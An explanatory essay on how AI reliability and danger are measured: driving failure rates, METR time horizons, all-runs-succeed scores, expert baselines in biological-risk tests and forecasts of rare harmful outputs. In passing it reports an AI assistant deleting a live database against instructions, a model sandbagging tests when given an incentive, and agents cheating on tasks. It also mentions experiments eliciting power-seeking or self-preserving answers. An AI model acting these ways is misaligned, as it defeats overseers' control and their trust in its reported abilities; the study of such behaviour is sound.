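The rarity of deaths is also the basis of an older argument that machine learning was far from ready to drive. Vance (2022), in *Humans are very reliable agents*, noted that researchers usually judge models by their average performance, while driving requires them to match people in rare, disastrous cases. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile and there is one death per 100 million miles, the failure rate per decision is

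$$\frac{1}{100 \times 100{,}000{,}000} = 10^{-10},$$

or one in ten billion. Vance compared this with about 99.9% accuracy for the best models on MNIST, a test of handwritten digits, and about 99.997% reliability for a text generator that the AI safety group Redwood Research had built to avoid failures. That left people about five orders of magnitude ahead.

The figure of 100 decisions per mile is a guess, and Vance presents the calculation as a rough estimate. With one decision per mile, the failure rate would be one in 100 million decisions, and with 1,000 it would be one in 100 billion. The number cancels out when comparing a human driver with a self-driving car over the same miles, but it does affect the comparison with a digit classifier, whose errors aren't measured per mile.

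A larger problem is that the two sides of Vance's comparison count different failures. A misread digit is an error whatever happens next, but most driving errors do no harm. As readers of the post pointed out, a driver who drifts towards the next lane can usually steer back. If $N$ is the number of decisions per mile, $\varepsilon$ the share that are wrong and $q$ the share of wrong decisions that end in a death, then

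$$\text{deaths per mile} = N \times \varepsilon \times q.$$

Vance's figure of $10^{-10}$ is the product $\varepsilon q$, the rate of fatal errors, while the figures for the models are $\varepsilon$ alone, the rate of all errors. A system that made errors as often as Redwood's, in 0.003% of decisions, would have a death rate no higher than that of human drivers if at most one in 300,000 of its errors was fatal. $q$ is small for human drivers too, partly because engineers have spent a century designing roads and cars so that mistakes are less likely to kill.

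The human figure is an average rate of rare disasters that includes drunk drivers, and nobody has chosen the conditions to make drivers fail. It is therefore not a worst case as defined earlier, either.

For less severe outcomes, the record since 2022 counts against Vance's comparison. If drivers make 100 decisions per mile, Waymo's data imply one injury crash per 27 million decisions for people and one per 149 million for Waymo's cars. Vance noted that self-driving systems combine several models in a larger framework, and such a system can evidently be much more reliable than a single classifier.

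The argument's warning about failures in conditions nobody anticipated is more likely to hold up than the rest of it. A flaw in Waymo's software is present in the whole fleet, whereas a careless person drives only one car at a time. If the flaw appears only in rare circumstances, such as an unusual flood or a new kind of road sign, it may not show up in hundreds of millions of ordinary miles.

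## Software tasks: success at 50 and 80 per cent reliability

Waymo can count rare failures because its cars do much the same job over hundreds of millions of miles. Evaluators of AI agents that write and repair software often have only a few hundred test tasks, and they usually record only whether each attempt succeeded. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, converts such results into a *time horizon*, the length of task at which an agent succeeds with a stated probability. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the agent takes. A 50% time horizon of two hours means the agent should succeed in about half its attempts at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

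Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks. In 66 of them, the work is a single step of 1 to 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97 take people between a minute and 30 hours, and seven are eight-hour research problems in machine learning. Each agent tried each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues marked every attempt as a success or a failure, then fitted a logistic (S-shaped) curve to each agent's results:

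$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ the task's length in human time, $h$ the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ the steepness of the curve. Solving for $t$ gives the horizon at any success rate:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

A success rate is the share of results that reach a fixed pass mark, not a percentile of quality. At an agent's 80% horizon, the 20th percentile of quality therefore lies roughly at the pass mark, but the success rate does not show how bad the worst 20% are. An agent may fail by saving a file in the wrong format or by deleting a database. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. METR's tasks would rarely expose such a tendency because, as Kwa and colleagues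 note, a single mistake has serious consequences in very few of them.

### Extrapolating to 99%

On the older suite of tasks, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. These two figures determine the curve:

$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln(289/27)} = 0.585, \qquad t_{0.99} = 289 \times \left(\frac{1}{99}\right)^{1/0.585} = 0.11 \text{ minutes}.$$

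An agent that completes half of all five-hour tasks would then be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about 7 seconds or less. But this is an extrapolation that the data can't confirm. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, which agrees with the rule for clean trials in the first section.

The older suite had 66 tasks of 30 seconds or less, from only five families of similar tasks. The curve for Opus 4.5 predicts a 97.6% success rate at 30 seconds. That may be too low, because two weaker models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, had success rates on the short tasks that round to 100%. But even 66 tasks without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 4.4%, so the 2.4% failure rate predicted by the curve could still be right.

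Faulty tasks are another obstacle to measuring high reliability. If 2% of the tasks have a wrong answer key or impossible instructions, no agent can score above 98%, and METR points out that every model's estimated 99% horizon would then be zero. When it built a newer suite in January 2026, METR (2026) changed or removed tasks that had confusing text or scoring errors, or that agents could easily pass by cheating.

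The answer also depends on the shape of the curve. In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) tried several alternatives, including a Cauchy curve, which allows for many more failures on very easy tasks. The table compares the Cauchy curve, the logistic curve and a normal curve (the running total of a bell curve), all passing through the same two points for Opus 4.5.

| Success rate | Logistic | Normal | Cauchy |
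|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 27 min | 27 min | 27 min |
| 90% | 7 min | 8 min | 1.4 min |
| 95% | 1.9 min | 2.8 min | 0.3 s |
| 99% | 7 s | 25 s | practically zero |

Even the 80% horizon depends on the curve, because its two parameters have to fit tasks of every length. If the curve predicts 99.9% success on a task and the agent fails, the failure counts against the fit as much as ten failures at a predicted 50%. A few surprising failures on easy tasks therefore flatten the whole curve, which tends to raise the 50% horizon and lower the 80% one. To show this, METR replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. This lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and almost doubled the 80% horizon to over two hours.

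### Claude Mythos Preview and the end of the scale

METR tracks the results on a web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The newest entry, dated 8 May 2026, is an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (older suite) | 4 h 49 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
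| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min |

The 80% horizon grew almost sevenfold from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, but part of the increase comes from changes in method. Until March 2026, METR used a fitting procedure that made every curve slightly too flat. Correcting it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised the 80% horizons.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite, which has about 230 tasks, only 31 of them eight hours or longer and none longer than 30 hours. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of three hours is better supported because it is well within the range of the tasks. But it comes from the same curve as the 50% horizon, so better results on long tasks can make the model look less reliable on short ones. If the 50% horizon is 16 hours, the curve implies a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes.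 If the 50% horizon is 32 hours and the 80% horizon stays the same, the 99% horizon falls to 50 seconds.

The intervals are wide even within the scale. For Opus 4.5, the 95% interval of the 50% horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A few tasks can also change the result considerably. When METR left out the tasks whose text and solutions are public, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of a few machine learning problems on which it had done very well. METR also found that fitting other reasonable curves could double the 80% horizons of recent models.

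### How often the human testers failed

The task lengths come from timing people, mainly contractors with about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. On most of the longer tasks, they received bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than the others. Kwa and colleagues defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, and estimated the length themselves for 21 tasks without usable times.

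People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts (95%) on tasks of up to 30 seconds, but in only 286 of 558 (51%) on the longer tasks. An appendix to the paper gives about 460 attempts for the same 286 successes, which would be 62%. On the longest tasks, the success rate was often below 50%. People's reliability therefore also falls as tasks get longer, although the real decline is slower than in these figures. METR's own staff did the short tasks, and the researchers had removed the ones that more than one person failed. On the longer tasks, the payment scheme encouraged contractors to guess or give up early and move on to work where they expected to earn more.

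Counting only the successful human attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose four people try a task. One finishes in one hour, another finishes in four, and the other two give up after eight. The geometric mean of the successful times is $\sqrt{1 \times 4} = 2$ hours, so the task counts as a two-hour task, although half of the people couldn't do it in eight. An agent that succeeds in half of its attempts matches the people's success rate, but its result is recorded as 50 per cent success on a two-hour task. Kwa and colleagues conclude that this bias leads them to underestimate the models, especially on long tasks.

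Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the testers, using the same method as for AI, and got about 1.5 hours, although METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in the same paper, so by this measure AI had already passed the testers in 2025. Kwa and colleagues think the payment scheme made the human figure artificially low. That is plausible, but nobody can say how much higher it should be without better data.

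The testers' unfamiliarity with the work biases the comparison the other way. On five issues from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' time horizons would be much shorter if METR measured task lengths in maintainers' time. A time horizon therefore depends on its reference population as much as a rank on the bar exam does.

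Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR for relying on an "exceedingly small, biased sample". The sample is small, averaging fewer than four successful attempts per task among the longer tasks that people completed. According to METR, 80% of individual times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. When a long task is rated too short, an agent's failure on it counts as a failure on a shorter one, which lowers the 80% horizon. METR's rough correction for this noise raises 80% horizons by about 20% and lowers the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, but both figures are very uncertain.

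METR cites research suggesting that people fail at 0.5% to 1% of trivial tasks. If that is right, the human 99% horizon would also cover little more than trivial tasks, so a 99% horizon of a few seconds for an AI agent would not show that people are more reliable.

### When every run has to succeed

An average success rate of 50% could mean that the agent has an even chance on every task, or that it always completes half of the tasks and always fails the rest. METR found a mixture of the two for OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

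Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed a measure that separates these cases. Their test puts an agent in charge of customer service for a shop or an airline, while a language model plays the customer. An attempt succeeds if the agent gives the customer the necessary information and leaves the company's database in the one correct state. The measure, written pass^k, is the chance that all $k$ independent runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks, so it is the opposite of best of $k$. If $c$ of $n$ runs of a task succeed, the estimate for that task is

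$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

the share of all possible sets of $k$ runs that contain no failure. With six successes in eight runs and $k = 3$, this is $20/56 = 36\%$. Cubing the success rate would give 42%, which is too high on average because of chance variation in the observed rate.

OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 61.2% of runs on the shop tasks, but in all eight runs less than 25% of the time. The eight-run figure would be $0.612^8 \approx 2\%$ if every task had the same 61.2% chance in each run, and 61.2% if the same tasks failed every time and the rest always succeeded. Newer models show a similar mixture of consistent and occasional failures. In *E-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-step work in software products with no partial credit, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3 had the best average of 11 models.

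| Agent and test | Average | Runs | All succeed, if all tasks are equally risky | All succeed, observed | All succeed, if the same tasks always fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, shop tasks (2024) | 61.2% | 8 | 2% | under 25% | 61.2% |
| Kimi-K3, E-Bench (2026) | 73.8% | 3 | 40% | 58.8% | 73.8% |

According to the published figures, which cover three runs per task, Kimi-K3 succeeded every time on 58.8% of tasks, twice on 16.1%, once on 12.7% and never on 12.4%, so its results were mixed on almost 29%. It solved 87.6% of tasks at least once. GPT-5.5 trailed it by 4.7 percentage points on that measure but by only 1.2 points on tasks solved every time, so the choice between them matters less to a user who needs every run to succeed.

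How the failures are distributed also affects what a user can do about them. If an agent always fails on the same kind of task, the user can learn to give those tasks to a person, and running the agent again is pointless. If it fails at random, another run will often work, but somebody has to check every result.

Models can differ much more in reliability than in their best performance. According to *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026), model scores on APIFlow-Bench, another test of tool use, span 44 percentage points when all five runs must succeed, but only 7 points when only the best of five runs counts.

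Rabanser and colleagues looked for progress over time. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks. With $\hat p_j$ as the observed success rate on task $j$ and $T$ tasks, their consistency score is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}(2\hat p_j - 1)^2,$$

which is 1 for a task that always succeeds or always fails and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. They found low consistency in all 15 models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. The true values are probably slightly lower still, since a coin toss repeated five times scores 0.2 on average instead of 0.

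Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. Part of the pattern may also come from the consistency score, which counts a weak model that fails a hard task five times out of five as perfectly consistent on that task. Faulty tasks can likewise raise an agent's consistency score while lowering its success rate, if the agent fails them every time. An earlier check had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench*, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the 26 that passed. Unlike the consistency score, all-$k$ success does not increase when a model fails a task every time.

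Measuring all-$k$ success in people would require a different test, because a programmer who has fixed a bug once will remember how, while an agent can start each run with no memory of the last one. Researchers would have to give each person a series of different tasks of equal difficulty, then separate the person's lapses from the effects of differences between the tasks.

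## Biological risk tests: expert percentiles as safety thresholds

A coding agent that gets better has more room to spare in most uses. When AI developers test whether a language model could help someone make a biological weapon, a high score is the warning sign, and improvement uses the room up. The deployment margin is then the distance by which the model stays below a danger threshold:

$$M = T_{\text{low}} - S_{\text{high}}.$$

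$S_{\text{high}}$ is an upper confidence bound on the best score that anyone could get out of the model, and $T_{\text{low}}$ is a lower confidence bound on the threshold. The threshold also needs a bound because developers often set it using the scores of a few human experts.

### Virologists tested on their own specialities

The best-known of these tests is the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions include images and can have more than one right option. Because virologists specialise narrowly, each expert answered a set of questions tailored to their own field. Götting and colleagues, who published the test in 2025, reported that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the experts on these tailored sets.

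Matching questions to each expert's speciality makes the comparison demanding for the model, because an expert would probably score lower on the whole test, which covers other fields too. It also means that experts may have answered different questions, so their scores don't form a single ranking. The 94% is the share of experts the model beat on their own questions. In a group of 35, for example, its 95% interval would run from 81% to 99%.

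SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, used the same method to build two further tests that it keeps private. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives SecureBio's results for all three, averaged over ten runs for each GPT-5 version. (A system card is the safety report that OpenAI publishes with a new model.)

| Test | Experts, on tailored subsets | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 without refusals |
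|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.6% | 42.0% | 41.4% | 37.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 30.8% | 58.3% | 53.7% | 42.9% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 32.4% | 49.2% | 48.0% | 48.2% |

By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had outscored every human expert on SecureBio's question-and-answer tests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Once a model outscores every expert, its percentile rank can't rise further, so the rank can't show whether the next model is more dangerous.

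### Human baselines in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI classifies a model's biological capability as High if the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated the model as High while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. It has done the same with its leading models since. OpenAI uses several kinds of human baseline as indicators, but none triggers the classification automatically.

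| Test | Format | Human baseline | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 multi-select questions | Median 22.1% | Not stated |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 short-answer questions | Median 42%, consensus 54% | 19 |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple choice | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | Not stated |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 short-answer questions | 80th percentile 36.4% | 12 |

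OpenAI doesn't define the consensus score, but it is presumably the score of the experts' pooled answers. Pooling cancels out individual mistakes, so the consensus score can be higher than almost any single expert's. On the tacit knowledge test, it is 17 points above the 80th percentile.

Whether a model counts as expert-level can therefore depend on the choice of baseline. OpenAI reported that all the models it tested alongside GPT-5 beat the 80th-percentile expert on tacit knowledge and that none beat the consensus. A reader could conclude either that the models were better than four in five experts or that they had not yet reached expert level.

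The question format also affects the comparison. In July 2025, OpenAI compared its models with an average human score of 40% on the virology questions. SecureBio then changed the questions so that several options could be right, and in August the baseline was a median of 22.1%. The models scored above the baseline both times, but a score of 35% would have been below the July baseline and well above the August one.

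### Scores from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2

| Test | GPT-5 (August 2025) | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Above the median | Above the median | Above the median |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Below the median | Below the consensus | Below the consensus |
| Tacit knowledge | Above the 80th percentile, below the consensus | Above or below the consensus, depending on refusals | Below the consensus without refusals; the Pro version just above |

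On TroubleshootingBench, GPT-5 scored one percentage point higher than o3, and GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than the models before it. The models therefore moved up the human distribution slowly on these tests and passed the weaker baselines long before the stronger ones.

GPT-5.4's result on tacit knowledge depends on how refusals are scored, because models sometimes decline to answer these questions or answer them only in part. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives the score both ways, and the model is above the 80% consensus if every refusal counts as correct and below it if none does. A model that refuses may still be able to answer, and someone might get around the refusal, so an evaluator who wants an upper bound on capability should count refusals as correct. By that rule, GPT-5.4 had already passed the consensus threshold on this test.

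GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs the same model with more parallel computation, scored 81.67% on that test, which is consistent with 49 correct answers out of 60. If the test has 60 questions, the Pro version answered one more correctly than the consensus baseline of 80%, and its score has a 95% interval from about 70% to 90%. OpenAI accurately describes the result as just above the baseline, but a test that small can't show whether the model's true accuracy is above or below 80%.

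Some of the baselines have stayed in use through several generations of models. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (30 October 2026) still included ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench and the virology questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) separates the tests for High capability from those for Critical, the level above. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi reports that the new models' results fell slightly on the tests for High and rose slightly overall on the tests for Critical. OpenAI classified both models as High.

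### An 80th percentile from twelve experts

TroubleshootingBench has the most precise-looking threshold, 36.4%, and it rests on 12 people with PhDs. In a group of 12, the 80th percentile is the tenth-lowest score. To see how far that could be from the 80th percentile of all such experts, let $N$ be the number of people in the group who score at or below the true value. Each of them does so with a probability of 0.8, so

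$$P(N = k) = \binom{12}{k}\,0.8^k\,0.2^{12-k}.$$

There is a 6.9% chance that all 12 experts score below the true 80th percentile and a 1.9% chance that at most six do. The range from the seventh-lowest score, near the middle of the group, to the highest therefore contains the true value 91% of the time. A 95% upper bound would require 14 experts, because with 12 even the top score is too low 6.9% of the time.

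The tenth-lowest of 12 expert scores could fall anywhere from the 52nd to the 95th percentile of the population the experts were drawn from. OpenAI would need about 250 experts to estimate that percentile to within five points either way.

Setting the threshold too high is the most serious error, because a model could then exceed the real 80th percentile while still appearing safe. A cautious evaluator would therefore use the lower bound. With 12 experts, this is the seventh-lowest score, which is close to the group's median even though the threshold is meant to represent the top fifth of experts.

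Luck in individual scores also tends to raise upper percentiles. Suppose experts' true abilities have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points and each expert answers 30 questions with a success rate of about 30%. Chance adds a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7/30}$, or 8.4 points, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8^2 + 8.4^2} = 11.6$ points. The 80th percentile of a normal curve is 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, so the measured threshold would be about 3 points higher than the 80th percentile of true ability. If every expert answered all 156 questions, the difference would be less than a point.

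The ProtocolQA baseline used 19 experts, which makes its median somewhat more precise. The range from the fifth-lowest score to the fifth-highest contains the true median 98% of the time, but that range still covers the middle 11 of the 19 scores. Like every rank, the median also depends on who counts as an expert. Here, experts needed a PhD and more than a year of laboratory work.

### The best score anyone can get

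A hospital or a software company needs its AI system to work reliably in everyday use, so the system's average and lower tail matter. For biological risk, the relevant measure is the best performance a determined user could elicit, because someone planning an attack can choose the strongest model, rewrite the prompt, repeat the question and keep the best answer. OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound on what its models can do, because better prompts, further training or more tools might raise them.

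An evaluator can underestimate $S_{\text{high}}$ by testing the wrong version of a model. Evaluators often use a "helpful-only" version, which developers have trained not to refuse, because they assume it will show more of the model's underlying ability. In SecureBio's results, however, the helpful-only GPT-5 scored about 11 points lower than the ordinary version on the pathogen test. Refusals were rare on these tests, so removing them could add little, and the two versions also came from different dates. The highest score of any version is the safer estimate.

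More computation can raise a model's score more than a new generation does. On a test of biochemistry knowledge, GPT-5.4 scored 31.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 32.3%, while GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computation, scored 39.3%. OpenAI had decided in advance to investigate further if the score jumped by 30% between models. It treated this as 30 percentage points, and even the Pro version's gain of 8.3 was well below that. But the threshold applies to each gain separately, so three successive gains of 8 points would add 24 without triggering an investigation. In July 2025, OpenAI cited the accumulation of small improvements as a reason for treating ChatGPT agent as High.

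Repeating the whole test and keeping the best score helps only a little. GPT-5's ten runs on the Virology Capabilities Test had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so the best of ten runs would average about 44%, compared with a mean of 41.4%. Choosing the best answer to each question across runs would raise the score much more, but only someone who can tell which answer is right could do that.

One of the newer tests shows how misleading a low score can be. Each problem has five candidates, exactly one of which is right, and the model isn't told how many there are. OpenAI set 50% correct as the level for concern. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on pass@4, which normally means success in at least one of four attempts, and OpenAI concluded that it had minimal capability. But a program that named one candidate at random each time would succeed at least once in four attempts with a probability of

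$$1 - 0.8^4 = 0.59.$$

Random guesses would thus exceed the level for concern. GPT-5.5 scored far below chance, so it must usually have named several candidates or none. Telling it that exactly one candidate is right might raise its score a great deal. The score is therefore weak evidence about its ability, and 50% is a poor threshold for this measure.

A model could also hold back on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-5.4's accuracy on one test fell by 6 percentage points when the model had an incentive to do badly. OpenAI reports that this happened only when the model had an explicit goal that a low score would serve. GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, and thezvi raises sandbagging as a worry when discussing its biology results. Those results contain no evidence of sandbagging, but a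 6-point drop would be enough to put a model that had just passed one of the human baselines back below it.

Leaked answers, by contrast, inflate scores. OpenAI first reported that a helpful-only o3 with web access scored 43% on ProtocolQA, one point above the median expert. After the company removed more results that gave the answers away, the same model's score fell below the median. The test has 108 questions, so one point is about one question, and the sampling error is about 9 points either way.

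### Novices in the laboratory

All these tests compare a model with experts, but OpenAI's definition of High is about what a novice could do with the model's help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues measured that directly in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to work alone on five laboratory tasks, three of which formed the core sequence. They let 77 randomly chosen participants use language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 use only the internet.

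The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. They included o3, which had outscored 94% of the virologists. Nevertheless, 4 of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%).

The result rules out very large effects but not large ones. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. At the upper end, language models would raise a novice's chance of success from 6.6% to about 17%. Two more successes among the people with language models would have given that group the higher success rate.

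Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to 12.3%.

Other results point to a modest benefit. On the core task that people found easiest, 68.8% of those with language models succeeded and 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference was significant, at 79.7% and 62.5%, but restricting the comparison to people who stayed can bias it if the two groups had different reasons for leaving. The group with language models was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. This is weaker evidence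 than it would be if the steps were independent, since the same people took part in many of them and anyone who reached a late step had passed the earlier ones.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that language models raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial because the planned one had very little statistical power, so it deserves less weight than a pre-specified analysis would.

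The contrast with the expert tests probably comes from the users. Experts write the test questions in technical language and include the relevant details, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. In the trial, the models often gave incorrect specifics on one of the tasks. The model users submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the other group but asked for the right materials about equally often. Those who used the models more did no better on the easiest core task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Seven experts who tried ChatGPT agent for OpenAI similarly thought its mistakes could set back a semi-experienced person by months, though they also saw a real threat from a resourceful novice who persisted.

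An expert percentile may therefore be a better guide to what a model could do for someone who already has training. SecureBio's main remaining concern about GPT-5.5 was that it could help experts with sophisticated planning. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested whether the model could assist biology experts and found no broad increase in dangerous capabilities over the helpful-only GPT-5.

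Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the trial is also a poor estimate of the worst case. It ended on 22 August 2025, only two weeks after GPT-5 was released, and models have since passed human baselines that the models in the trial had not. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or connect the tasks into one project, which made their work easier than a real attempt. But they could work only four hours a day and could not study at home, limits that a determined person would not face. Because misuse requires only one success, the nine of 153 participants who finished matter more here than the average participant.

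The same calculation applies to the trial. Suppose a regulator considers a model dangerous if it doubles a novice's chance of success, which sets the threshold at a ratio of 2. The trial's upper bound is 2.62, so the margin is −0.62, even though people with language models did slightly worse than those without. If 6% of people succeeded with or without a language model, a trial would need about 250 people in each group for the upper bound to typically fall to 2.

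## Harmful outputs and Go programs: failures that a test sample misses

The biology trial had 153 participants, so it could not have measured an outcome that occurs once in 100,000 attempts. Outcomes that rare still matter for a chatbot that answers a million prompts a day. If it gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 100,000, it will give about ten a day, but a test of 1,000 prompts will contain none 99% of the time. By the $3/n$ rule, 1,000 clean answers show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%, which would allow up to 3,000 harmful answers a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent in use.

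An opponent can make a rare failure common even without this volume. The clearest evidence comes from the board game Go, where programs far stronger than any person have lost most of their games against opponents that amateurs can beat.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A test that records only whether each answer is harmful doesn't show how close the model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this using each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If the model refuses a request 9,999 times out of 10,000 and complies once, the elicitation probability is 0.0001. Many prompts that look safe in a normal test have small but nonzero elicitation probabilities.

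Much of the risk in use comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. A test of 1,000 prompts usually won't include the riskiest prompt in a million, so Jones and colleagues estimate its probability by extrapolation. They first convert each probability $p$ to a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

which rises with $p$. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts with a score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that for many distributions the logarithm of this share is close to a straight line in the upper tail:

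$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b.$$

Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to $1/n$ then gives the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds:

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}.$$

(The paper prints this formula with a minus sign before $b$, which doesn't follow from its previous line.) Converted back to probabilities, the formula becomes

$$-\log p_n = e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}.$$

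Since $a$ is negative, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\log p_n$ by the same factor, which is less than 1. In an invented example, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. $-\log_{10} p_n$ has fallen from 6 to 4, so each further tenfold increase in prompts multiplies it by two thirds.

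| Number of prompts | Probability that one of them exceeds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

The forecast is sensitive to the few scores behind it. If the second value in the table were 1 in 30,000, the forecast for a million prompts would be 1 in 72. A threefold difference in the test would therefore produce a nearly fivefold difference in the forecast.

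The same line can be used to forecast the share of prompts above some threshold, or the chance of at least one bad output when the model answers each of $n$ prompts once:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i).$$

The chance of at least one harmful output can be high even when each prompt is very unlikely to produce one. If a million prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so, the overall chance is 99.995%.

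### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 topics. The researchers split these into small test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000 that simulated deployment. For most experiments, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling any answers. As a baseline, they fitted a normal curve to all the scores, whereas the method fits a line to the top ten.

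The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one bad output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of their forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten, and that this rose to 86% when they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000. The overall figures imply that the forecasts also have a tail of large errors. If 72% of the errors are at most 1 and the average is 1.7, the other 28% must average at least 3.5, a factor of about 3,000.

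The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the normal curve's 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because a developer might release a model because of them.

Many sentences can convey the same harmful information, so the probability of any one sentence understates the risk. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly forecast whether any prompt would produce the keyword more than half the time. They also tested whether different instructions from an application's developer could make a model choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Where no instruction in the test set had done so more than half the time, the method's average error was 0.14 on the probability scale,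 compared with 0.18 for the normal curve.

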